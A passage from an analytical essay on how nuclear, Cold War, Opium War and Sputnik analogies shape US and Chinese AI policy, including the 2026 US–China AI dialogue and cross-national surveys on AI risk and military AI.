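On that last point he contradicts Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. They could reply that he is thinking of retaliation after an attack, while they rely on sabotage before one. But their threat works only if governments believe in it, and a well-read historian living among AI experts in Silicon Valley saw no sign of it seventeen months after they published.

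His pessimism depends partly on his choice of Hiroshima as the analogy, which was a deliberate act of war by the only country that had the weapon. A serious AI accident would have more in common with Chernobyl. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by the end of September governments had adopted two conventions, one on early warning of nuclear accidents and one on helping the countries affected. They did so even though Chernobyl had harmed some countries far more than others and the Cold War was still going on. This shows that rivals can agree on something useful within months, but the conventions were modest and didn't limit anyone's reactors, so they don't prove that an AI disaster would lead to strict controls.

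### Slowing down in September 2026

By August, more than a thousand people at the leading AI companies had signed an open letter calling for slower development. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay asking the whole industry to slow down and promised to give independent auditors permanent access to Anthropic's systems. Altman agreed within an hour. On 13 September, Trump answered that America was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Common Dreams. On 14 September, Vice President JD Vance called the companies' request for regulation a Trojan horse.

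In Vance's comparison, which comes from legend, the companies are the Greeks, regulation is the wooden horse, and the government is Troy, which should refuse the gift. The suspicion has some basis, because large companies can often afford rules that would ruin smaller competitors. But supporters of a slowdown could tell the same story with AI as the horse and themselves as the priest who, in Virgil's version, warns the Trojans and is ignored.

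Those supporters mostly used nuclear history. *Out Of Control*, an opinion article in the Orlando Sentinel (1 October 2026), argues that governments are doing less about AI than they once did about nuclear weapons. It treats the claim that restraint only helps a rival as an excuse that arms builders have always used. Yet it also says that scientists and leaders have had little influence over the growth of nuclear arsenals. If that were true, the nuclear record would be weak evidence that restraint works. But the superpowers eliminated most of their nuclear weapons after the mid-1980s, which supports the article's case better than its own account of the history does.

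Earlier in the summer, two writers had disagreed about the precedents for a complete ban. Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, proposed in the magazine Persuasion that governments prohibit superintelligence and enforce the ban on the principle of "trust but verify". He noted that people had also doubted nuclear non-proliferation, and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their bombs, and deterrence may explain much of why there has been no nuclear war. Miotti wants a ban with no exceptions. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is a closer precedent for that, and the Soviet Union's violations of it show that countries might cheat.

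A reply in Persuasion, *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, instead compared AI to the printing press, railways, cars and aviation. It argued that societies dealt with such inventions by setting clear standards at low cost to the businesses involved. This approach suits a technology whose accidents are limited, since engineers can learn from one crash how to prevent the next. It does not help with a system that its makers might be unable to stop, a danger the reply dismissed as science fiction. The reply also listed recombinant DNA, but scientists paused some of that research until the Asilomar conference, so this example is a precedent for slowing down.

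Describing AI development as a race can also support the case for slowing it down. *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, distinguishes competition over resources such as chips, competition over deployed weapons, and races that governments regard as a matter of survival. It associates competition over resources most closely with war, and argues that a race for survival can give rivals a reason to cooperate. Amodei and Ferguson both appeal to that reason. Trump seems to see AI as a contest for leadership, in which a pause only helps rivals.

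American policy at the end of 2026 followed neither view consistently. In June, David Feith of the Hudson Institute told Congress that the government had still not carried out the AI Action Plan's promises on chip controls. Stan (2026) reports in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* that Xi offered cooperation on AI before meeting Trump in Shenzhen in November. According to Rogers, Trump's administration was still arguing over whether to tighten the chip controls when he left for Shenzhen.

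## How the race and Cold War analogies are read in China

American officials who compare AI with the Manhattan Project or the space race cast China as the rival, like Nazi Germany or the Soviet Union. Chinese officials reject that role. They have their own national story about technology, in which foreigners defeated China because it had fallen behind, and Chinese scientists later caught up under embargo. That story can justify as much spending on AI as American talk of a race can. Most of the evidence for how Chinese people read these comparisons comes from speeches, official texts and scholars' articles. The one survey discussed below covers students at two universities.

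### The Opium Wars and "two bombs, one satellite"

The First Opium War (1839–1842) began after Chinese officials destroyed British merchants' opium. Britain had steamships that could fight their way up rivers, and China had nothing to match them. China ceded Hong Kong Island and opened five ports to British trade. In a second war, British and French troops burned the emperor's Summer Palace outside Beijing. Chinese schoolbooks treat these defeats as the start of a "century of humiliation" that ended with the Communist victory in 1949. The usual lesson is the maxim *luohou jiu yao aida*, "the backward will be beaten." The wording probably comes from Stalin, who told Soviet factory managers much the same in 1931.

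Like the Munich analogy, the maxim warns against weakness, but it refers to technological weakness rather than a lack of resolve. Someone who accepts it has little reason to support a pause in AI, because China would fall further behind while others continued. It also makes American chip controls look like an attempt to keep China backward.

President Xi Jinping connected this history with AI in a June 2014 speech to China's academies of science and engineering. He said he had long wondered why Chinese science began to fall behind in the late Ming dynasty, in the seventeenth century. He then described the rapid progress of AI and robots and asked whether Chinese manufacturers could compete. He wanted them to develop their own technology and win as much of the market as possible.

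The maxim oversimplifies even Chinese history. When Japan attacked in 1894, China had two German-built battleships larger than any Japanese ship, but it lost, partly because its fleet was short of ammunition and badly led. If that war is a guide, a country also has to use its technology well. China's AI+ Initiative, which aims to spread AI through the economy, fits this lesson better than a contest to build the most powerful model does.

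The success story is "two bombs, one satellite", a phrase that refers to China's nuclear bombs, guided missiles and first satellite. In 1957 the Soviet Union promised to help China build a bomb. It broke the promise in June 1959 and withdrew its experts the next year. Chinese scientists carried on and named their first bomb "596" after the year and month of the Soviet refusal. They tested it in October 1964, exploded a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and launched the satellite in 1970.

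Xi used the story in April 2018, ten days after the United States cut the Chinese company ZTE off from American parts. On a visit to Wuhan that included a chip factory, he said China had built "two bombs, one satellite" under a foreign blockade by relying on itself and concentrating its resources, and should now do the same for key technologies. In April 2025, at a Politburo meeting on AI, he called for a "new whole-nation system" to master advanced chips and basic software. That phrase is the official term for similar state-led research, adapted to a market economy.

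The policy resembles the one Americans draw from the Manhattan Project. But China has never used its bomb, and promised on the day of the first test never to use one first, so Chinese speakers can praise the programme without having to defend an attack like Hiroshima. Their version leaves out the extensive Soviet help before 1960 and the fact that the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen trained in America, which deported him in 1955. It also leaves out that the government kept the programme going during a famine that killed tens of millions of people.

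The programme is a better model for AI chips than for AI software. Chinese scientists in 1960 knew a bomb was possible and had one customer for it. Chinese chipmakers are likewise trying to make something that foreign companies already produce. DeepSeek, by contrast, grew out of a private hedge fund. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the real gap with the United States was between originality and imitation, and that China could not remain a follower forever. A national effort to reproduce foreign technology wouldn't close that gap.

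Chinese technologists also draw analogies from American history. In March 2015 Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, proposed a state-backed "China Brain" project for AI and likened it to the Apollo programme. That was a year before AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol, part of what Kai-Fu Lee called China's Sputnik moment. Baidu would clearly have benefited from the project, much as OpenAI would have benefited when Altman told American officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project".

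### "Cold War mentality"

Chinese officials often answer American talk of technological rivalry by accusing the speaker of a "Cold War mentality", meaning the habit of dividing the world into camps and treating a rival's gain as one's own loss. The foreign affairs committee of China's legislature made this accusation in June 2021 about an American bill to fund research in AI and other technologies. The Chinese embassy in Washington repeated it in August 2022 about the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidised American chip factories. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 similarly opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI.

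The accusation is itself a historical analogy, since it likens today's United States to the United States of the Cold War. Chinese officials object to the rest of the comparison, in which China is the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union lost the Cold War, and the Chinese Communist Party has spent decades studying how to avoid the same fate. The comparison also fits China's history badly. Chinese troops fought Americans in Korea, but China nearly went to war with the Soviet Union in 1969 and worked with the United States against it from the 1970s.

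From 1952 to 1957, the United States and its allies restricted exports to China more tightly than exports to the Soviet Union, so Chinese officials have some historical basis for calling the chip controls a return to the Cold War. The complaint about rivalry is less convincing, because China's own 2017 plan aims for first place in AI by 2030.

### A "trap" in the nuclear analogy

Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) argue more fully against comparing AI to nuclear technology in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Escaping the Trap of the Nuclear Analogy"), which examines why people make the comparison and what they get wrong. Both are associate professors at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and their article appeared in Peking University's journal of international politics. They cite May, Jervis and Khong, so they judge analogies by much the same standards as American scholars. They also cite Zhang Qingmin and Pan Lijun's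 2010 study of analogies in Mao's foreign policy, a subject Khong had left to specialists on China.

Su and Jia identify two errors, one of which they call the "disruptive technology" error. People group AI with nuclear technology because each seemed far more powerful than anything else of its time, but two technologies can both be exceptional without being alike in other ways.

Su and Jia think the differences between nuclear technology and AI matter more than the similarities. Nuclear technology came out of secret laboratories and has a limited set of uses, whereas AI grew through openly shared research and is most valuable when it spreads widely. They borrow a contrast from Denis Hayes, the American environmentalist who organised the first Earth Day. He argued in the 1970s that nuclear power needed central control, while solar power suited loose, local organisation. Su and Jia think AI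 is more like solar power.

Nuclear and AI risks also differ in how well they are understood. A nuclear regulator knows what the dangers are but may not know where they are, which Su and Jia call "information asymmetry". With AI, neither the regulator nor the developer can say in advance what will go wrong, which Su and Jia call "common ignorance". Inspections would probably help less with AI because inspectors would not know what to look for.

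The point about exceptions is a good answer to anyone who compares AI with the bomb simply because both are revolutionary. It is weaker against narrower comparisons, such as the claim that both raise the problem of which side should make concessions first. That problem helped to defeat the Baruch Plan.

Su and Jia call the other mistake the "Cold War error". The United States and the Soviet Union hardly traded with each other, and each led a bloc. The American and Chinese economies, by contrast, depend on each other, and many other countries and companies have a say in AI. Like Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, Su and Jia fear that talk of winning could help cause an arms race. They also expect that an AI treaty modelled on the NPT would remind developing countries of how that treaty restricted countries that were late to test nuclear weapons. Developing countries might then rush to develop AI before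 anyone could set the rules, a worry that India's experience makes plausible.

Su and Jia's main example of a Cold War policy is the American AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025. They argue that embargoes push the target to develop its own substitutes, and that DeepSeek's free release of its models shows a blockade can't work. DeepSeek is weaker evidence than they suggest. The company trained its models on Nvidia chips, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that its problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. The free release therefore doesn't prove that chip controls have no effect on training. Su and Jia also write that regulators should control the components through which AI spreads instead of its final uses, which is close to the reasoning behind chip controls.

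They distinguish people who believe an analogy from people who use it to win support for a policy. They put American hawks in the second group, accusing them of promoting the Cold War comparison to mobilise Americans behind a tougher line on China, but offer no evidence of what the hawks privately think. Johnson's note to himself about Munich is a reminder that politicians may believe the comparisons they make in public.

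To calm the public, Su and Jia recommend comparing AI to the internet, biotechnology, the steam engine, food safety and electricity, for which they cite Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. They also mention aspartame and polyethylene, which, like AI, go into many other products. These comparisons fit the everyday uses of AI well. But choosing a comparison because it calms people also uses analogy to manage opinion, which is what Su and Jia accuse the hawks of doing. Their preference for open technology and fewer export controls also serves the interests of China, which is under embargo, much as Nvidia's arguments serve its own interests.

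### Borrowing from the Cold War

Some Chinese scholars reject the race story but still look to the Cold War for ways to limit the danger. Xiao Qian is deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing, which published her essay *Beyond the AI Race* in May 2026. Xiao (2026) argues that race talk hides how much the American and Chinese AI industries share, rewards speed over safety and makes each side see the other's precautions as hostile.

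Xiao worries most that one government could mistake an accident for an attack. If a Chinese AI system malfunctioned and disrupted American computers, officials in Washington might be unable to tell whether the disruption was intentional, and because such systems act so fast, they might have little time to find out.

Her precedents are the hotlines, arms control agreements and confidence-building measures of the Cold War. She suggests that the two countries exchange methods for testing AI safety, rehearse accidents together, agree on what their terms mean and look for ways to communicate when an AI incident occurs. She doesn't propose a comprehensive treaty.

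Xiao can consistently reject the Cold War frame and still use its institutions, because the argument relies only on the premise that even the United States and the Soviet Union, which trusted each other very little, found it worthwhile to prevent an accidental war. If so, two countries that trade heavily with each other should be able to do the same. Su and Jia say that Soviet–American cooperation against the spread of nuclear weapons offers little guidance for AI, because it relied on controlling scarce materials and large plants. Hotlines require only that someone answers, so this objection doesn't apply to them.

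The history does weaken Xiao's case in another way. The Soviet–American hotline dates from June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. Su and Jia note that such crises drove the control of nuclear weapons, and that there had not yet been one involving AI. The precedent may therefore show only what rivals do after a crisis. A hotline also does not guarantee that rivals will talk. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

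Unofficial talks had already done some of the preparatory work. Tsinghua University's CISS, Xiao's centre, has held 14 rounds of discussions on AI and security with the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, since October 2019. According to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), the most tangible product of these discussions is a glossary, first published in August 2024, that sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side.

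### A dialogue with two names

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI. On 24 September China's Commerce Ministry announced that the first round had taken place during trade talks in the United States, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. Vice Premier He Lifeng and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led it. During Xi's visit to Washington that week, the two governments gave the dialogue a permanent form and agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which differ in small but telling ways:

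| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| The channel covers | SI incidents | AI incidents |

Trump dislikes the term "AI" and calls the whole technology "super intelligence". The White House said he and Xi had agreed to use his term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese text still used "AI". *贝森特* (2026) ("Bessent"), a report by the Chinese-language broadcaster Phoenix on Bessent's plans for the next talks, put the Chinese words for "super intelligence" in quotation marks.

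Both governments seem to mean the same technology, but most writers on AI use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far beyond human ability. Anyone who read the American text in that sense would conclude the channel covered only systems nobody has built. Xiao had proposed talks on terminology to prevent such misunderstandings.

The International Business Times report that quotes both texts calls the channel "nuclear-hotline-style" in its headline, but the comparison doesn't appear in the passages it quotes from the two governments. The 1963 hotline was a teleprinter link that let leaders in Washington and Moscow exchange written messages quickly in a crisis, after important messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. Delay is a smaller problem today, but in an AI incident, neither government may know what has happened, and the company that made the system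 may find out first.

A Soviet–American agreement of 1971 is a closer precedent. Each side promised to tell the other at once about any accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. Chinese negotiators appear to want similar rules. According to Zaobao's *中国官媒* ("Chinese State Media"), a social media account run by China's state broadcaster set out their agenda for the next round on 2 October. Under that agenda, the two sides should first agree on what counts as a major risk and which behaviour means that a model is seriously out of control. They should then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if one side fails to report.

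Trump was less interested in rules. Zaobao also reports that he said on 29 September that he did not want to govern AI together with Xi, because that would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors. Bessent described more modest aims on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to share testing methods and alert each other to serious incidents while continuing to compete. These aims are much the same as Xiao's programme, although that doesn't prove either government took them from her.

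On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and Chinese ministries objected. Three days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Xi called for cooperation against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

Bessent went further on 20 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that both leaders opposed launching any "major military operation" without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An Algorithm Must Not Decide on Life and Death") reports that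 the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems. It also cites a narrower precedent from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would cover far more, but nobody has explained whether a commander would have to approve each attack or only the whole operation.

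Officials set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("The US–China AI Dialogue Begins"), but it is unclear whether the meeting took place. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What Should the US–China AI Dialogue Discuss Next?") proposed another subject, what developers must do before they release a system. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

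### Students at two universities

*Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024) provides some evidence of what one small group of Chinese people thinks. It was published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. From 18 to 20 April 2024, Corvino and Li surveyed 1,028 students, about half from Tsinghua University and half from Peking University, the two most prestigious universities in the country. They recruited participants through online forums open only to current students and paid each 3 to 20 yuan.

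Eighty per cent of the students agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and 85.3 per cent that the Chinese government should regulate it. Forty-three per cent opposed a worldwide six-month pause on large AI systems, and 35 per cent supported one. Only 17 per cent were worried that AI could eventually threaten the human race, while 64 per cent were not.

The students ranked AI that doesn't follow human intentions last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. Corvino and Li note that AI also came last when the research group Rethink Priorities asked American adults a nearly identical question. Still, when the students chose the most worrying risk from AI itself, extinction received the second-highest number of first-place votes, after surveillance and the loss of privacy.

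In the result most relevant to the race, about 61 per cent of the students disagreed that AI "will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States", and 26 per cent agreed. Corvino and Li take this as a belief that safety requires cooperation. That is the natural reading, but a student who thought AI would be unsafe whatever the two countries did would also have had to disagree. The survey didn't ask about the Cold War, the Opium Wars or any other episode, so it can't show whether the students rejected the race story, and someone can want cooperation on safety while hoping that China wins.

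These students aren't representative of the Chinese public. They are young, study in Beijing and passed exceptionally competitive entrance exams, and many know people who work on AI. Even within the two universities, the sample included only forum users who chose to take part. Their views matter mainly because some of them will later run ministries and companies.

Political caution may also have affected the answers. The survey was anonymous, but students had to give their WeChat IDs to receive payment, and the majority views on regulation and on cooperation with the United States both matched government policy. Corvino and Li acknowledge that they could not rule out such caution, but they point out that many Americans also support regulating AI, so the students may have meant what they said.

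## What surveys across countries have measured, and what they cannot show

Larger polls have the same gap as Corvino and Li's survey of students. Pollsters have asked people in many countries who leads in AI, how dangerous the technology is and whether armies should use it. They have seldom, if ever, asked what people think of comparisons between AI and Sputnik, Munich or the atomic bomb, so their results are only indirect evidence of how people receive historical analogies.

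### Who leads, and who ought to

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* describes a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 Americans. Respondents rated the importance of American leadership in developing and using AI from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). Thirty-seven per cent chose 10, and 72 per cent chose 6 or more. When asked how concerned they would be if China became the leader, 38 per cent chose 10, and 72 per cent again chose 6 or more.

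To find out why Americans felt this way, RAND compared the ratings with how familiar people said they were with applications such as ChatGPT and self-driving cars, controlling for sex, education and age. People more familiar with AI rated American leadership as more important, but they were about as worried about Chinese leadership as everyone else. RAND infers that many Americans want to lead because AI looks promising, and that their worry about China has more to do with China than with AI. This is plausible, but it is based on a correlation, not on reasons people gave. People who know AI well may also follow the news more closely and hear AI described as a race more often.

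The enthusiasm looked weaker a year later, but most of the apparent fall may come from where one draws the line on two different scales. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026, in which 43 per cent called it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Pew's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) shows that another 34 per cent called it "somewhat important", which brings the total to 77 per cent, slightly above RAND's 72.

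Among Americans aged 65 and over, 56 per cent said leadership was extremely or very important, compared with 26 per cent of those under 30. Memories of the Cold War may not explain this gap, because a person who was 65 in 2026 was born after Sputnik. Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to give those answers, by 54 per cent to 34 per cent.

Neither survey made people weigh leadership against anything else. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter regulation of AI even when told that the United States might lose its lead as a result. So people who rate leadership highly don't necessarily accept the lighter regulation usually associated with the race. Similarly, Zhang and Dafoe found that people's views on military investment did little to predict their views on cooperation.

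For other countries, the largest recent source is a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by Public First, a British research firm. The countries were Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam (GZERO Media, 2026). China was not included. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports that majorities in Japan, India and Vietnam and just over half of Americans regarded the United States as the dominant AI power. Respondents in the other eleven countries saw China as the leader, and in Germany only 23 per cent named the United States.

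The American result is hard to reconcile with Pew's. In Pew's survey, 12 per cent of Americans said their country was more advanced than China in developing AI, and 36 per cent said China was. Pew also let people say that the two were about equal (18 per cent) or that they weren't sure (33 per cent). To reach Public First's figure, about three-quarters of those two groups would have had to pick the United States if pressed. Perhaps they would have, but the questions may also have differed in substance. Dahlkamp writes of the dominant "AI superpower", whereas The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* describes the same poll as one about capability and innovation. A person could think American companies dominate the business and still believe Chinese engineers are ahead.

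The international result is also uncertain. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, which draws on a 2026 survey in 32 countries, states that people largely see the United States as the front-runner but gives no figure.

These perceptions matter for the Sputnik comparison, which makes little sense to people who believe their own side is still ahead. They also show that much of the world sees the AI race as a contest between other countries. In Public First's poll, as reported by The Next Web, people most trusted AI models from their own country. Japanese models came next, with American models just behind, and opinion on Chinese models was divided. A Brazilian or a Pole who hears that "we" must not lose to China has no obvious reason to feel included, though pollsters don't seem to have asked whether they do.

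### AI and the bomb on a list of threats

The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, commissioned a poll in August 2024 on climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI. The Elders' *Existential threats* reports 10,659 respondents in the United States, South Africa, Brazil, India and Indonesia, although the five national samples it lists add up to 10,452. Across the five countries, 76 per cent agreed that climate change was a significant threat, compared with 71 per cent for pandemics and 60 per cent for AI.

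The figure for nuclear weapons is 58 per cent, level with AI, but the two can't be compared. The nuclear figure is the share who saw nuclear weapons as "a source of insecurity", and someone who believes in deterrence can call a weapon dangerous and still feel safer for having it. The Elders' own summary ranks pandemics below "nuclear risks", but the published percentages don't show this.

Even a perfectly matched pair of questions would show only how people rank the dangers, not whether they accept an analogy between them. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement also only ranked them. A person might think AI is as dangerous as nuclear war because it could help someone design a virus, and so want public health measures in response. Another might think AI is much less dangerous than nuclear weapons but still want inspectors like those of the IAEA, because large data centres are easy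 to find. To find out whether people accept the analogy, a pollster would have to ask whether what worked with nuclear weapons would also work with AI.

Respondents may also think of nuclear weapons very differently. GlobeScan's *Global Attitudes toward Nuclear Weapons* reports that in many countries without nuclear weapons, large proportions of people either believed their country had them or didn't know whether it did. Across 27 such countries, 36 per cent wanted their country to develop nuclear weapons and 37 per cent did not. Support was strongest in Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and Indonesia, and Japan was among the countries most opposed. Someone who wants their country to have nuclear weapons could take the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons as a reason to build AI quickly.

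Answers in Indonesia also depend heavily on the question asked. In the Elders' poll, 69 per cent of all respondents supported total nuclear disarmament, including 62 per cent in the United States and 66 per cent in India. Since the samples were of similar size, the other three countries, including Indonesia, must have averaged about 72 per cent. Many Indonesians may want every country to give up nuclear weapons, but want Indonesia to have them as long as others do, which is close to India's old position on the NPT.

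People can also rank a threat highly without being moved by it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. They wrote the paper to advise campaigners, and the messages they compared concerned types of harm, not historical episodes. But they suggest that nuclear campaigns succeeded where warnings about AI have not because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and in the 1980s many still remembered bombed cities. If so, a comparison with Hiroshima might make the danger of AI feel more real, but they did not test this. They also say that such pictures are part of every schoolchild's curriculum, but this is an assumption, and a test would need to measure whether people know the pictures.

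### Weapons that choose their targets

Studies of military AI come closer to the arms race analogy, and at least one randomly assigned the texts that participants read. The older polls asked about autonomous weapons in general. In 2018 Ipsos asked 18,795 people in 26 countries how they felt about weapons that would select and attack targets "without human intervention". Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* reports that 61 per cent were opposed and 22 per cent in favour. Support was highest in India, where 50 per cent were in favour and 37 per cent opposed.

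In China, 32 per cent of respondents supported these weapons and 60 per cent opposed them, compared with 24 and 52 per cent in the United States. Support and opposition could both be higher in China because only 8 per cent of respondents there took neither side, compared with 24 per cent of Americans. The difference between the countries may reflect how readily people in each panel take a side as much as what they think of the weapons.

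*Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, describes an experiment on public support for using autonomous weapons in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to the Peace Research Center Prague's summary, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, the researchers varied what respondents read about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Information about risk had a similar effect in all four countries, and the enemy's identity had no significant effect. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall than the rest.

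The result about the enemy is relevant to the Munich analogy because speakers who use it usually want the audience to see an aggressive state. If respondents treat such a state much like a terrorist group, calling an enemy an aggressive state may not by itself make them more willing to use these weapons. But both enemies in the experiment were threatening, so it doesn't show what a comparison with Hitler would add.

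*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a scale from 1, "not at all appropriate", to 7, "completely appropriate". The uses ranged from finding supply routes in satellite pictures to a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention".

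That last use received the lowest rating in every country, but its average fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. The paper puts the middle at 3.5, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4. People were more accepting of uses that didn't involve killing. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in overall support, so two people from the same country typically differed far more than the German and American averages did.

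People's views of AI in general best predicted their support for military AI. Each additional point on a scale of AI's perceived benefits went with 0.45 of a point more support, and each point of hawkishness with 0.17. People who saw greater risks in AI were also slightly more supportive, by 0.10 of a point. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some respondents may consider AI so powerful that their country can't go without it if others are building it. That would be the reasoning of an arms race. But they acknowledge that their data fit other explanations too. Some people may regard AI as important, and so give high ratings to its benefits, its dangers and its military use.

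They also found that trust in particular countries was linked to support for military AI only in some places. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who distrusted Russia were more supportive. The link was weak, with a difference in support of roughly 0.3 of a point between people at the top and bottom of the seven-point trust scale. Trust in China had no clear association with support anywhere, including in Taiwan and the United States. If talk of a race with China had made Americans want military AI, one might expect Americans who distrust China to support it more, although people can distrust China without having thought about its AI.

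None of these studies assigned a historical analogy at random. A single query of arXiv, an online archive of research papers, for an experiment that did so for AI in more than one country returned three papers, none of which reported one. The search did not cover the wider web, news reports or PubMed, an index of medical and psychological research, so such an experiment may exist elsewhere.

### Whether an answer means the same thing everywhere

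Suppose that Chinese and German respondents have the same opinion of military AI, but the Chinese word for "appropriate" is a little weaker than the German one. The Chinese will give higher ratings, and a careless reader will conclude that they are keener on military AI. Measurement equivalence is the condition that rules this out. Statisticians describe a person's answer *x* to a question as

*x* = *τ* + *λη* + *ε*

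where *η* is the person's actual opinion, *λ* is how far the answer moves when the opinion changes by one unit, *τ* is the answer someone gives when the opinion is at zero, and *ε* is chance. In the example, *τ* is higher in China.

Survey answers can be equivalent across countries at three levels, each stricter than the last. The loosest requires only that the same questions belong together in every country. The second also requires each question to have the same *λ*, which measures how strongly answers reflect the underlying opinion, so that researchers can compare how opinions relate to one another. Only the third, which also requires the same *τ*, the baseline level of answers to each question, lets them compare national averages. Jungherr and colleagues tested all three levels with a questionnaire translated from German. The six questions met the first two as a single scale, but met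 the third only when split into separate scales for lethal and non-lethal uses. The researchers therefore compared countries on each scale separately, a precaution that many published rankings of countries lack.

Even experienced pollsters are unsure how well answers to questions about AI can be compared across countries. Gallup described its 2026 World Poll, in more than 140 countries, as the first real test of whether its definition of AI produces comparable answers. Pew Research Center left the United States out of parts of one international analysis because it could not directly compare the two samples.

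An experiment avoids part of the problem. If researchers randomly divide the people in one country into two groups, *τ* is the same for both and drops out when they subtract one group's average from the other's, leaving *λ* times the change in opinion. To compare effects across countries, researchers need *λ* to be equal, but not *τ*. The text that people read before answering must also be comparable across countries, and tests of the answer scale cannot establish that.

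Online panels consist of people with internet access who have agreed to answer surveys, and in poorer countries they tend to be richer, younger and more urban than the population. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), an experiment on trust in AI, surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, but its samples in China and Russia represented only urban adults. Random assignment still gives a fair estimate of the effect on the kind of people sampled. But if a historical comparison has more effect on educated people, and one country's panel is more educated than another's, the difference between the panels will look like a difference between the countries.

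People may also hide their opinions where the state restricts speech. If everyone in a country shifts their answers by the same amount, the error cancels out in an experiment, just as *τ* does. It doesn't cancel out when the text people read reminds them of the approved answer. Chinese officials regularly condemn a "Cold War mentality", so a comparison with the Cold War reminds Chinese respondents of the government's view, while the control group gets no such reminder. The difference between the groups then reflects both persuasion and caution about contradicting the government.

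A list experiment reduces this risk. Some respondents see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. Others see the same four plus a sensitive one. The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of people who agree with the sensitive statement, without anyone having to say so individually. The method needs many more respondents than a direct question does, because answers to the harmless statements add noise.

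### "Sputnik" in Washington and Moscow

An American who hears "this is our Sputnik moment" is meant to feel overtaken and to support spending on science, but for a Russian, Sputnik is when the Soviet Union overtook the United States. Kirill Dmitriev, the head of Russia's sovereign wealth fund, used the English phrase to announce a triumph in July 2020. "It's a Sputnik moment," he told CNN about his country's Covid-19 vaccine, which Russia then named Sputnik V.

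A word-for-word translation of the American sentence would therefore give Russians a different treatment. It might make them proud or complacent, or it might confuse them, because the speaker would seem to be celebrating while describing alarming facts. *Sputnik* is also the ordinary Russian word for a satellite. If the text had no effect on Russian support for AI spending, that would not show that Russians are less responsive to history than Americans are.

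The alternative is to draw the same lesson from a different episode. The nearest Russian counterpart to the American shock over Sputnik in 1957 is probably Hiroshima, which prompted Stalin's all-out effort to build a bomb.

| | Same wording | Same intended lesson |
|---|---|---|
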